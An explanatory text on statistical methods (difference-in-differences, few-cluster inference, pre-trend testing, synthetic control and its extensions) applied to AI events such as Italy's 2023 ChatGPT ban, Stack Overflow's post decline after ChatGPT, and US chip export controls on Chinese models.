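
### Italy without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023 and lifted the ban in late April. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, point out that the regulator gave no warning and acted for reasons unrelated to the economy, so the ban was probably unexpected.

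Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the ban to study more than 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain who use GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. To avoid Easter, they compared Monday to Thursday of the week before the ban with the same days of the week after it. Most users do nothing on GitHub on a given day, so the main outcome is whether a user did any productive work there. Their regression also allows Italy and the comparison countries to have different linear trends.

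| Outcome | Users | Average level | Effect of the ban, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any productive work | All | 23.1% | +0.6 | 0.8 |
| Any productive work | Less experienced | 23.4% | +1.9 | 1.1 |
| Any productive work | Experienced | 22.9% | −0.8 | 1.1 |
| Share of proposed code changes accepted | Less experienced | 2.6% | +1.2 | 0.35 |
| Closed a reported problem | All | 1.4% | −0.45 | 0.22 |

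The ban had no clear effect on overall output. Less experienced users (those who opened their accounts in 2017 or later) seem to have done slightly more work without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of it. A possible reason is that ChatGPT often misled them. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which it answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly.

The evidence for better work is stronger than the evidence for more work. The two experience groups differ by 2.7 percentage points in the chance of doing any work, with a standard error of 1.5, so the difference is not quite significant at the 5% level. For accepted changes, the difference is 1.5 points with a standard error of 0.6.

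Several checks support the main pattern. Leaving out each comparison country in turn did not change it, and the result for accepted changes stayed significant after a correction for the number of outcomes. When the ban was assumed to have come a week earlier, or before Easter 2022, the estimated effects were mostly small and insignificant. The study measures only a partial loss of one tool, because other AI tools, including the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, remained available and the ban was easy to evade. Searches for software that hides a user's location jumped within days.

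The first version of the study, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), analysed about 8,000 users and reported that the ban cut Italian developers' output by around 50% for two business days. Output here means software releases, which 2.4% of users with an employer or other organisation on their profile made on an average day. The main table reports eight effects, covering four outcomes in two groups of users, and only this one is significant. If the eight tests were independent and there were no true effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be 34%. The later version uses broader measures of output and finds no overall fall.

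The end of the ban offers a further check, because a real effect should disappear when access returns. *Beyond Code* (2025) makes this check by comparing weekly activity in Italy with that in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban.

### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

A comparison group is harder to find for the release of ChatGPT itself, because most of the world got access on the same day. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer questions, with four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were Stack Overflow's Russian-language version and a Chinese equivalent, since OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at.

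The data cover 74 weeks on five sites, or 370 observations. Because the sites differ greatly in size, the outcome is the logarithm of weekly posts, so the parallel-trends assumption applies to percentage changes. The estimate of *β* is −0.163, which corresponds to a fall in posts of 1 − e<sup>−0.163</sup>, or 15%, relative to the other sites. Clustering by month, with 17 clusters, gives a 95% interval of about 4% to 25%. The effect grew as people adopted ChatGPT and reached about 25% within six months.

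Weekly posts on Stack Overflow had been falling long before ChatGPT, from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, or roughly 10% a year. The weeks studied after the release came, on average, 36 weeks later than those studied before it. If the comparison sites had been stable, the old decline alone would have produced an apparent effect of about −7%. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues therefore allowed each site its own trend, and the result held.

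Some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT anyway, so the comparison sites probably lost posts too. That would make the 25% estimate too small, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call it a lower bound. They also declined to extend the analysis beyond May 2023. By then, capable models were becoming available in Russia and China and improving at mathematics, so the comparison sites were affected too. The same will happen to most comparison groups for a popular AI system, so the design works only for a short period.

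Both studies measure the effects of access to AI, not the pace of AI progress. The Italian ban did not make ChatGPT less capable, and posts on Stack Overflow don't show how fast models improve.

### Thousands of observations, one affected group

Kreitmeir and Raschky have 290,864 observations, one for each user on each day, but only one country, Italy, had the ban. The estimate includes the full effect of anything else that changed Italian programmers' activity that week, such as a local deadline or good weather, and adding more Italian users would not remove it.

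Suppose there is one affected group and *G* comparison groups, each with *m* people. The change in a group's average has two sources of noise. One is a shock common to the whole group, with standard deviation *σ*<sub>group</sub>, and the other is individual variation, with standard deviation *σ*<sub>person</sub>. Then

SE = √[ (*σ*²<sub>group</sub> + *σ*²<sub>person</sub>/*m*) × (1 + 1/*G*) ]

As *m* grows, the individual part shrinks towards zero but the group part stays the same. The published standard errors for Italy account for correlation between the same user's days, but not for shocks common to a whole country. If such shocks typically moved the share of active users by 1 percentage point, they alone would produce a standard error of √(1 + 1/3) = 1.15 points. For less experienced users, the total standard error would rise from 1.1 to about 1.6, and the estimate of 1.9 would be only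 1.2 standard errors from zero.

Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) showed that the usual standard errors can be far too small. They invented laws, assigned them to random American states and years, and estimated their effects on women's wages using real data. Up to 45% of the invented laws appeared to have an effect that was significant at the 5% level. The main reason was autocorrelation, since a state with unusually high wages one year tends to have them the next. The Stack Overflow study faces a similar risk because it treats different months as independent, while a slow drift in one site's popularity can last for years. The 2023 preprint, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs), used data from 2019 onwards and had 1,150 observations instead of 370. Its standard error was no smaller, at 0.061 compared with 0.058, partly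 because it also estimated a trend for each site.

Donald and Lang (2007) suggest treating each group's average change as a single observation when there are few groups. If the shocks are normally distributed and equally variable, the analyst can use Student's *t* distribution with *G* − 1 degrees of freedom. For Italy and its three comparison countries, that leaves two degrees of freedom, and an estimate must be 4.3 standard errors from zero to be significant. For Stack Overflow, with three degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 3.2. Its 15% fall would then be significant only if the changes on the four comparison sites had a standard deviation below

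0.163 / (3.18 × √1.25) = 0.046

or about 4.6%. The 25% fall at the end of the period would allow about 8%.

Clustering the standard errors by country or site does not solve the problem. When only one group is affected, the regression fits that group's average change exactly, so the formula counts no error in that average and the estimate looks far too precise. The wild cluster bootstrap is also unreliable here. *Inference with few treated units* (2025) explains that the problem depends on the number of affected groups, not their share of the total. A single affected group's shock is not averaged out, whether there are five groups or five thousand. *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters* (Alvarez and Ferman, 2023) adds that such an estimate does not converge to the true effect as the data grow, and that its errors need not follow a normal distribution.

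Conley and Taber (2011) use the comparison groups to estimate how large the missing shock might be. In the simplest case, the analyst calculates how much each comparison group's change differs from the comparison groups' average, then checks how often these differences are as large as the estimated effect. The method doesn't assume that shocks are normally distributed, but it needs many comparison groups whose shocks resemble those of the affected group. If the analyst counts the affected group as one of the possible draws, the p-value can't fall below 1/(*G* + 1), where *G* is the number of comparison groups. This minimum is 0.25 for Italy and 0.20 for Stack Overflow. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 comparison groups.

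Ferman and Pinto (2019) adjust this method for groups of different sizes. Averages over small groups vary more, so an analyst who judges a large group by the departures of small ones will overestimate the shock it is likely to have. Their correction estimates how the variance depends on group size and rescales each departure. Suppose the variance of a group's change is 1 + 300/*m*, where *m* is the number of people in the group. The standard deviation is then 2 for a group of 100 and about 1 for a very large group, so the analyst halves the small group's departure before using it to judge the large one. The correction would matter for Stack Overflow, which had 58 million posts in the data, while two of the comparison sites had about 300,000 each. But it can't make up for having only four comparison sites.

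### Did export controls slow Chinese models?

In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the aim as slowing Chinese progress in AI and lists further restrictions in October 2023 and December 2024. An event study would test whether Chinese models improved more slowly than they would have without these controls, and American models are the natural comparison group.

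The first difficulty is measuring how the groups compared before the event. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. But that whole period falls after the first controls, and ECI scores from before October 2022 are few and very uncertain.

The result also depends on whether the gap is measured in points or months. Suppose Chinese models always follow American ones seven months later. If the American pace rises from 8 to 15 points a year, as it roughly did in 2024, the gap grows from 4.7 to 8.8 points while the lag stays at seven months. A difference-in-differences estimate in points would then wrongly show that the controls had hurt Chinese models by about 4 points.

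Releases are also so irregular that the choice of end date can determine the result. The next table lists a leading model from each country at three dates, with Epoch AI's scores. The score for o1 comes from a later edition of the index than the others.

| | January 2025 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese model | DeepSeek-R1, 139.33 | Qwen3 Thinking, 145.26 | Qwen3-Max, 145.28 |
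| American model | o1, 142.67 | Grok 4, 147.42 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.99 |
| Gap | 3.34 | 2.16 | 8.71 |

DeepSeek released R1 only weeks after the December 2024 restrictions, too soon for them to have affected it, so January 2025 can serve as the "before" period. The Chinese score had risen by 1.2 points more than the American one by July, but by 5.4 points less by December. The same design therefore suggests that the new rules were harmless or very damaging, depending on whether the comparison ends in July or December.

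Measuring the gap in months has the same problem. If the gap is the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese score, it grows by a month for every month without a new Chinese record. In the blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 recommends comparing fitted trend lines instead. This makes the gap steadier but requires enough releases to estimate each line's slope.

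### A gap of 3% or nine months

Recent estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models seem to contradict each other. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April 2026. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg Intelligence report that the gap on the LiveBench benchmark had fallen to 3% from 15% earlier in the year. Later that autumn, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that China's lag could grow to nine months, from three to six. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American model 65.

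Part of the contradiction comes from the measures. DeepSeek's best score on LiveBench was 81.1 and Anthropic's was 83.4, but a small difference between high scores can represent months of progress. Only three of the top fifteen models on LiveBench were Chinese. The Artificial Analysis index had recently changed its method, which lowered Chinese models slightly. Qian finds in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year consistently place Chinese models behind, despite frequent claims that they are catching up.

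Commentators often judge the controls only by whether the gap narrowed or widened. An article in Lawfare calls them a cautionary tale because the gap narrowed over three years of restrictions, but it might have narrowed faster without them. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that supports the controls, argues that they did slow China, and cites Chinese founders who name chips as their main constraint. The founders' statements are useful evidence that the controls have some effect, but they aren't enough to estimate how many months the controls delayed China's progress.

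### Why American models are a poor comparison group

The controls also violate the design's assumptions. Chinese firms stockpiled chips in advance and used cloud services to get around the controls, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). If a laboratory had stored enough chips for eighteen months, comparing the year before the controls with the year after would show no effect, even if progress slowed later.

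Firms also kept buying chips that the rules allowed. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 relied on the H800, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with the earlier controls. FDD instead credits older chips and rentals abroad. In either case, DeepSeek had hardware that the controls did not stop, so its success is weak evidence about what stricter controls would do. Smuggling weakens the evidence in a similar way. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls enforcement leaky, so even a perfect comparison would measure the effect of the controls as enforced, not the effect of cutting China off from chips.

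The two countries' models also influence each other. Researchers everywhere read the same papers, and some laboratories use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to it. If distillation is common, faster American progress also speeds up Chinese progress, which can hide the damage the controls do.

Spillovers can also run in the opposite direction. Chips that Nvidia can't sell to China may go to American laboratories. Suppose the controls reduce Chinese models' gains by 1 point a year and the extra chips increase American models' gains by 1 point a year. Difference-in-differences would then put the effect on China at −2 points a year, twice the true loss.

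Finally, the policy has no single date. Each new restriction took effect while Chinese laboratories were still adapting to the last one, so the "before" period of every later event already includes earlier controls. Some announced rules never fully applied. In January 2025 the United States issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have required export licences for many more countries, but *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the government rescinded it in May, before its main obligations took effect. According to Brookings, Chinese authorities would not let companies rely on American chips even if the companies wanted to, so a shortage of American chips in China is no longer the result of American controls alone.

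The closest research mostly measures outcomes other than the pace of AI progress. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* suggests that the restrictions may have made models that users can run and adapt themselves more valuable, which concerns the kind of models Chinese laboratories build rather than how fast the models improve. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies, in which the affected firms spent more on research and filed more patents. But research spending and patents at chip companies don't show whether Chinese AI models lost ground. Miller (2025), in *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI*, sensibly judges the controls separately on China's chipmaking, its models, and its share of the market for AI infrastructure. The effect on chipmaking should be easier to identify, because fewer other influences come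 between the policy and the outcome.

A comparison within China might work better. Tom's Hardware reports that the United States recently tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in other Asian countries, and that the laboratory Zhipu AI allegedly delayed releases as a result. DeepSeek is moving to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. An analyst could compare Chinese laboratories that depended heavily on rented chips with those that did not. American companies were also tightening their defences against distillation at the time, but this comparison would remove that influence if it affected both groups equally. The sample would still be only a handful of laboratories, and those that lost access might already have differed from the others.

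### Testing for earlier differences

Analysts usually support the parallel-trends assumption by showing that the groups moved together before the event. Kreitmeir and Raschky, for example, ran a joint test and found no significant difference between less experienced Italian users and the comparison group before the ban. But the test used only three daily coefficients, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

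Suppose China and the United States each release twelve frontier models in the two years before a policy and twelve in the two years after, with a scatter of 1.5 points. Chinese models fall behind by 1 point a year both before and after the policy, which has no effect. Each country's slope before the policy has a standard error of 0.69, as in the invented series used earlier, so the difference between the slopes has a standard error of 0.98. A test for different trends before the policy would detect the drift only about 18% of the time. Comparing the average gap before and after the policy would produce a false effect of −2 points with a standard error of 0.87, and the result would be significant about 64% of the time.

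Roth (2022) ran simulations based on papers in three leading economics journals. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) reports that, in these simulations, differences in trend between groups that the usual tests would catch only half the time often caused a bias at least as large as the estimated effect.

*Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?* (2018), an earlier working paper by Roth, shows that keeping only the studies that pass the test can also increase bias when the trends differ. The studies that pass are those in which noise happened to hide the difference, and the same noise can distort the estimated effect. If the trends are parallel, the estimate stays unbiased. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) simulated studies with no true effect but a drift of 0.10 standard deviations per period. The false effect was significant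 in 72% of all the studies and in 25% of those that passed the test, so screening helped but left the false-positive rate at five times the intended 5%.

An alternative is to require an interval narrow enough to rule out an important difference, as for any other claim of no effect. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) develops such tests for earlier trends. In the invented example, the 95% interval for the difference in trend extends 1.9 points a year on each side of the estimate, so no result could show that the drift was below 1 point a year.

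Rambachan and Roth (2023) drop the requirement of exactly parallel trends and ask how large a departure would overturn the conclusion. One version of their method assumes the departure changes from one period to the next by at most *M* times its largest such change before the event. With *M* = 1, the groups may drift apart as fast after the event as they ever did before it. Another version extends the earlier difference in trend and lets its slope change by a limited amount in each period.

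Suppose China's lag behind the United States was 7, 8, 6 and 7 months at half-yearly intervals before a new rule, and 10 months half a year after it. The lag is already a comparison between the two countries, so the estimated effect is its increase from 7 to 10 months, or 3 months. The largest earlier change between consecutive measurements was 2 months.

| Assumed limit | Effect after half a year (lag of 10 months) | Effect after a year (lag of 11 months) |
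|---|---|---|
| *M* = 0 | 3 | 4 |
| *M* = 0.5 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 6 |
| *M* = 1 | 1 to 5 | 0 to 8 |
| *M* = 1.5 | 0 to 6 | −2 to 10 |

After half a year, the conclusion that the rule widened the gap holds as long as *M* is below 1.5. After a year, the estimate is larger, but the conclusion holds only if *M* is below 1, because the possible drift has had twice as long to build up. These ranges leave out sampling error, which would make them wider. The actual lag has been much less steady, varying from 4 to 14 months since 2023, so an increase from six months to nine in late 2026 would be well within that range.

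## Building a comparison from several unaffected units

When no single country or company closely matches the one an event affected, a combination of several may. Suppose a rule applies to one laboratory, and one of its rivals has been improving faster than it has and another more slowly. Neither rival alone shows what the laboratory would have achieved without the rule, but a weighted average of the two might.

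Synthetic control chooses the weights by calculation instead of judgement. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, set out the standard version:

1. Collect a donor pool of similar units that the event did not affect.
2. Choose a weight for each donor so that the weighted average follows the affected unit as closely as possible before the event. No weight may be negative, and they must add up to one.
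3. Check the fit before the event, and abandon the method if it is poor.
4. Subtract the weighted average from the affected unit's outcome after the event. This gap is the estimated effect.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every donor, as if the event had happened to it, to see how large a gap arises without any event.

With *Y*<sub>*t*</sub> for the affected unit's outcome in period *t*, *X*<sub>*jt*</sub> for donor *j*'s and *w*<sub>*j*</sub> for donor *j*'s weight, the gap is

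gap<sub>*t*</sub> = *Y*<sub>*t*</sub> − Σ *w*<sub>*j*</sub>·*X*<sub>*jt*</sub>

In the simplest version, a computer finds the weights that minimize the sum of squared gaps before the event. Analysts can also match other characteristics that help predict the outcome.

Abadie and colleagues' main example is Proposition 99, a Californian law that raised the tax on cigarettes by 25 cents a pack from 1989 and paid for campaigns against smoking. They dropped states that ran similar programmes or raised their own cigarette taxes sharply, which left 38 donors. Five received any weight: Utah (0.33), Nevada (0.23), Montana (0.20), Colorado (0.16) and Connecticut (0.07). Over the 19 years before the law, cigarette sales in this mix typically differed from California's by less than 2 packs per person a year. Over the next 12 years, California's sales were on average almost 20 packs per person a year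 lower than the mix's.

Readers can inspect these weights and object to them, which is much harder with an ordinary regression. The weights also depend only on data from before the event, so researchers can publish them before the results are known, as Abadie (2021) points out in *Using Synthetic Controls*. For a rule with an announced start date, publishing them early would stop anyone from choosing the comparison that gives the most striking answer.

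### One rule and five laboratories

In an invented example, a rule applies to laboratory A from the fifth half-year onwards but not to laboratories B, C, D and E. The table gives each laboratory's best index score.

| Half-year | A | B | C | D | E | Synthetic A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 110 | 104 | 100 | 96 | 105 | 0 |
| 2 | 109 | 116 | 112 | 104 | 98 | 110 | −1 |
| 3 | 119 | 124 | 116 | 112 | 104 | 118 | +1 |
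| 4 | 123 | 130 | 124 | 116 | 108 | 123 | 0 |
| 5 (rule in force) | 128 | 138 | 130 | 124 | 112 | 131 | −3 |
| 6 | 133 | 146 | 138 | 130 | 118 | 138 | −5 |

The best weights are 0.5 for B, 0.5 for D and zero for the other two. C's scores are closest to A's, but they rise when A's lag and vice versa, so the average of B and D fits better. Moving a tenth of the weight from B to C would raise the sum of squared gaps before the rule from 2.0 to 4.3.

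After the rule, A averages 4 points below its synthetic control. A difference-in-differences estimate that weights all four rivals equally would show a loss of only 2.1 points, partly because E, the slowest to improve, lowers their average.

To judge whether a gap is unusual, Abadie compares the typical error (the root mean square of the gaps) after the event with that before it. For A it is √((0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4) = 0.71 before the rule and √((9 + 25)/2) = 4.1 afterwards, a ratio of 5.8. The next table shows the same calculation for each laboratory in turn, as if it were the affected one.

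| Laboratory | Best weights | Error before | Gaps after | Error after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 B, 0.50 D | 0.71 | −3.0, −5.0 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| B | 0.60 A, 0.40 C | 6.0 | +9.2, +11.0 | 10.1 | 1.7 |
| C | 0.68 B, 0.32 E | 1.5 | +0.3, +0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.47 A, 0.06 C, 0.47 E | 0.37 | +3.5, +3.8 | 3.7 | 10.0 |
| E | 1.00 D | 6.7 | −12.0, −12.0 | 12.0 | 1.8 |

B and E have the largest gaps after the rule, but their synthetic controls already fit poorly before it, so their ratios are small. D's ratio is larger than A's, even though no rule applied to D, because nearly half of D's synthetic control is A. The rule held A back, which lowered D's synthetic control and made D look unusually successful.

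The placebo p-value is the share of all units, including the affected one, whose ratio is at least as large as the affected unit's. Here it is 2/5, or 0.40. Abadie recommends a one-sided version in small samples, partly because placebo runs that use the affected unit tend to produce gaps in the opposite direction. If the analyst decides in advance to count only shortfalls after the event, D's ratio becomes zero, leaving A with the largest ratio and a p-value of 0.20.

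### Why four rivals are too few

As in difference-in-differences with one affected group, the p-value has a minimum. With *J* donors, it is 1/(*J* + 1), so significance at the 5% level requires at least 19 donors. With four donors, the p-value would be 0.20 even if the rule had caused A to lose 50 points. California's squared error was about 130 times larger after the law than before it. That ratio was higher than in any of the 38 donor states, so the p-value is 1/39, or 0.026.

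An analyst could reach 19 donors by adding small laboratories, but most of them would be poor comparisons for a leading laboratory. Counting each laboratory's models as separate donors would not help either, because models from the same laboratory are not independent.

The calculation also treats every unit as equally likely to have been the affected one, but regulators don't choose companies at random. If A had a 40% chance of being the regulated laboratory, perhaps because it was the largest, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.40. If the rule was written for A, there is no meaningful random assignment to compare it with. Using their own version of the test, Lei and Sudijono (2024) found in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* that the California result could lose significance at the 5% level if some states' chances differed from an equal chance by a factor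 of about 1.4.

Their test is meant to get more information from small donor pools. It compares the affected unit with every possible pair of donors. For each pair, the analyst builds synthetic controls for all three units from the remaining donors and finds which unit has the largest ratio. The p-value is the share of comparisons in which the affected unit does not have the largest ratio. With five laboratories there are six comparisons, so the p-value would be zero if A had the largest ratio in all six.

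That zero would be misleading. Lei and Sudijono prove only that, for thresholds up to 1/(*N* − 1) with *N* units, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/*N*, which is 0.20 for five laboratories. In simulations with 30 states, the test gave far fewer false alarms than this limit allows and could detect large effects at a 2% threshold, where the ordinary placebo test can never detect any. But the test might not do as well with only five laboratories.

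### Leaders, short histories and rivals

A weighted average cannot be higher than its highest donor. New Hampshire sold more cigarettes per person than any other state in Abadie and colleagues' data in every year before 1989, so no mix of states could match it. Its synthetic control was typically off by almost 60 packs. A laboratory that leads on every measure has the same problem, and rules for the most capable systems are most likely to affect such a laboratory. In the invented example, B leads in every period, and its best synthetic control is about 6 points too low before the rule.

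Matching changes in the score instead of its level can solve this, but only if the leader would have kept improving at the same rate as the others. That is doubtful in AI, because followers can catch up by copying published methods, while a leader may have more money and computing power. Changes are also noisier than levels. If each score has an independent error of 1.5 points, the difference between two scores has an error of about 2.1 points.

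A short history makes a good fit less convincing. Suppose each laboratory's score has an independent error of 1.5 points, as in the earlier invented series. Even if the average of B and D perfectly described A's underlying progress, chance would typically separate A's score from it by

1.5 × √(1 + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 1.8 points

The synthetic control missed by only 0.71 points before the rule, which is a closer fit than even a perfect comparison would normally give. This suggests that the weights have matched some of the noise. That noise will not recur after the rule, so the typical gap would rise to at least 1.8 points even if the rule had no effect, and the ratio of the error after the rule to the error before it would be about 2.6. The placebo test allows for this to some extent because the donors' weights also fit noise, but how much noise they fit varies from one laboratory to another.

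California had 19 years of data before its law, compared with four half-years in the example. When the history is short, a larger donor pool can make the problem worse, because more combinations of units can match the noise. A longer history does not solve this if the relationship between the units has changed. OpenAI's pace seems to have risen in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, so weights fitted to 2023 could be badly out of date by 2026. Abadie suggests including strong predictors of the outcome other than its past values. For laboratories, those would be training compute, spending and staff numbers, which companies often keep secret.

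Donors may also respond to the event. If B hires researchers who leave A because of the rule and gains 2 points, the synthetic control rises by 0.5 × 2 = 1 point and the estimated loss is 1 point too large. If B instead follows the same rule voluntarily and loses 2 points, the estimated loss is 1 point too small. Readers can easily calculate these errors from the published weights if they can estimate how much each rival gained or lost.

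Abadie uses this kind of reasoning for West Germany, whose income after reunification in 1990 was lower than that of its synthetic control. Austria has 42% of the weight in that control. If reunification also hurt Austria's economy, for example because German demand and investment moved east, West Germany's true loss was larger than the estimate.

The alternative is to remove any donor that may have responded. Without B, the best remaining mix for A is 90% C and 10% D. The typical error before the rule triples to 2.1 points, the estimated average loss falls from 4.0 points to 2.8, and the ratio falls from 5.8 to 1.5. The smallest possible p-value also rises to 0.25. With so few donors, removing one to avoid bias can leave the analyst with almost no usable comparison.

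Another check, which Abadie calls backdating, is to assign the event an earlier date than the real one. When he moved German reunification back to 1980, the synthetic control still followed West German income closely until about 1990, when a gap appeared. This is persuasive evidence that the method can forecast West German income. The five-laboratory example has too little history for a similar check.

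### Three extensions and their assumptions

**Synthetic difference-in-differences** (Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues, *Synthetic Difference in Differences*, 2018) lets the weighted average differ from the affected unit's level by a constant amount, provided the two move in parallel before the event. It also gives more weight to the earlier periods that best predict the donors' outcomes after the event. Each unit's change is its average outcome after the event minus Σ *v*<sub>*s*</sub> × its outcome in period *s*, where *v*<sub>*s*</sub> is the weight of earlier period *s*. The estimated effect is the affected unit's change minus the weighted average of the donors' changes.

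This would help with leader B. Its best synthetic control is too low by 5.4, 5.8, 6.2 and 6.6 points in the four periods before the rule. Allowing a constant difference of 6 points reduces the typical error from 6.0 to 0.45. But the gap was growing by 0.4 points every half-year. If it kept growing, it would average 7.2 points over the next two half-years, and an analyst who assumed a constant 6 would find an effect of 1.2 points that didn't exist. Giving more weight to the most recent periods would reduce this error but not remove it.

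In their November 2020 draft, Arkhangelsky and colleagues compared three methods using the Californian tobacco data.

| Method | Estimated change, packs per person a year | Standard error | Estimate ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | −27.4 | 16.4 | −1.7 |
| Synthetic control | −19.8 | 7.7 | −2.6 |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences | −13.4 | 7.6 | −1.8 |

All three methods suggest that smoking fell, but the largest estimate is twice the smallest, and only the ordinary synthetic control is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Arkhangelsky and colleagues argue that their own estimate is often more credible when the methods disagree. But their theory for its standard error relies on large panels, and five laboratories over six half-years make a very small one.

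**Conformal inference** avoids the limit on the p-value by comparing periods instead of units. *An Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Method for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls* (Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu, 2017) assumes an effect, such as zero, and subtracts it from the data. It then fits the weights to all periods, including those after the event. If the assumed effect is right, the errors after the event should look like those before it. The test rearranges the errors across periods and counts how often those placed after the event are at least as large as the actual ones.

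If we assume that the rule had no effect, the best weights in the invented example change to 0.625 for B and 0.375 for E. The errors in the six half-years are then 0.25, −0.25, 2.5, 1.25, −0.25 and −2.5. The absolute values of the last two add up to 2.75. There are 15 ways to choose two of the six periods, and nine of them give a total at least that large, so the p-value is 9/15 = 0.60. The ordinary synthetic control showed a loss of 4 points, but with so few periods the new weights can fit most of that loss and spread the rest across all six half-years.

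The test also assumes that errors before and after the event would have been interchangeable. This assumption fails if a laboratory tends to stay above or below its trend for several releases. In that case, an analyst can shift the whole series, which keeps neighbouring errors together. But six periods allow only six shifts, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. A p-value of 5% would take 20 periods, or ten years of half-yearly scores.

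*Synthetic Controls for Experimental Design* (2021) describes a related method that fits the weights on only some of the periods before the event, then compares the remaining ones with the periods after it. The weights therefore can't absorb the effect. In the example, holding back two of the four earlier periods would leave only two for choosing the weights, and the smallest possible p-value would again be 1/6.

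**Bayesian structural time series** use a forecasting model instead of rearrangements. *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models* (Brodersen and colleagues, 2015) treats the outcome as the sum of a slowly changing trend, a combination of unaffected series and random noise. The analyst first states how much the trend is likely to drift and how strongly the series are likely to be related. The model updates these estimates with data from before the event, then forecasts a range of outcomes had the event not happened. The combination can allow negative weights or weights above one, so it can extrapolate to a laboratory that leads all its donors.

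The number of donors does not set a minimum p-value for the forecast method, but the width of the forecast range depends on the assumed drift. Suppose the noise is 1.5 points and the trend drifts by a random 1 point each half-year. After two half-years, the forecast error is √(1.5² + 2 × 1²) = 2.1 points, so a loss of 5 points is outside the 95% range of about ±4. If the trend drifts by 2 points each half-year, the range is about ±6.3 and includes the same loss. An analyst can hardly tell these two amounts of drift apart from four earlier scores, so the analyst's starting beliefs would largely decide the result. The method also assumes that the donors did not respond to the event and that their relationship with the affected unit stayed the same.

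### Which AI events suit the method

Synthetic control suits Italy's ban on ChatGPT better than it suits a rule that applies to one frontier laboratory. Many other countries kept access to ChatGPT, so an analyst could build the comparison from many more countries than the three in the GitHub study. Daily activity on GitHub would provide a long history for choosing the weights. The analyst would still have to account for public holidays that fell on different dates in different countries, and for Italians who evaded the ban.

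An estimate of how a chatbot's launch affected Stack Overflow would have to use other websites as donors. There are plenty, but those most like Stack Overflow also lose visitors to chatbots, and those that don't, such as a gardening forum, may have little in common with it. A close match over several years before the launch would answer part of this objection.

American export controls on chips are the least suitable of the three. Few countries have laboratories near the frontier, and the controls may have affected American laboratories too. Abadie warns against averaging units that are very different from the affected one. For example, a mix of the United States and a country with much weaker models might match China's past scores almost perfectly but not show how Chinese laboratories would have progressed with unrestricted access to chips. The United States may have most of the computing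 power, and the weaker country may mainly copy others.
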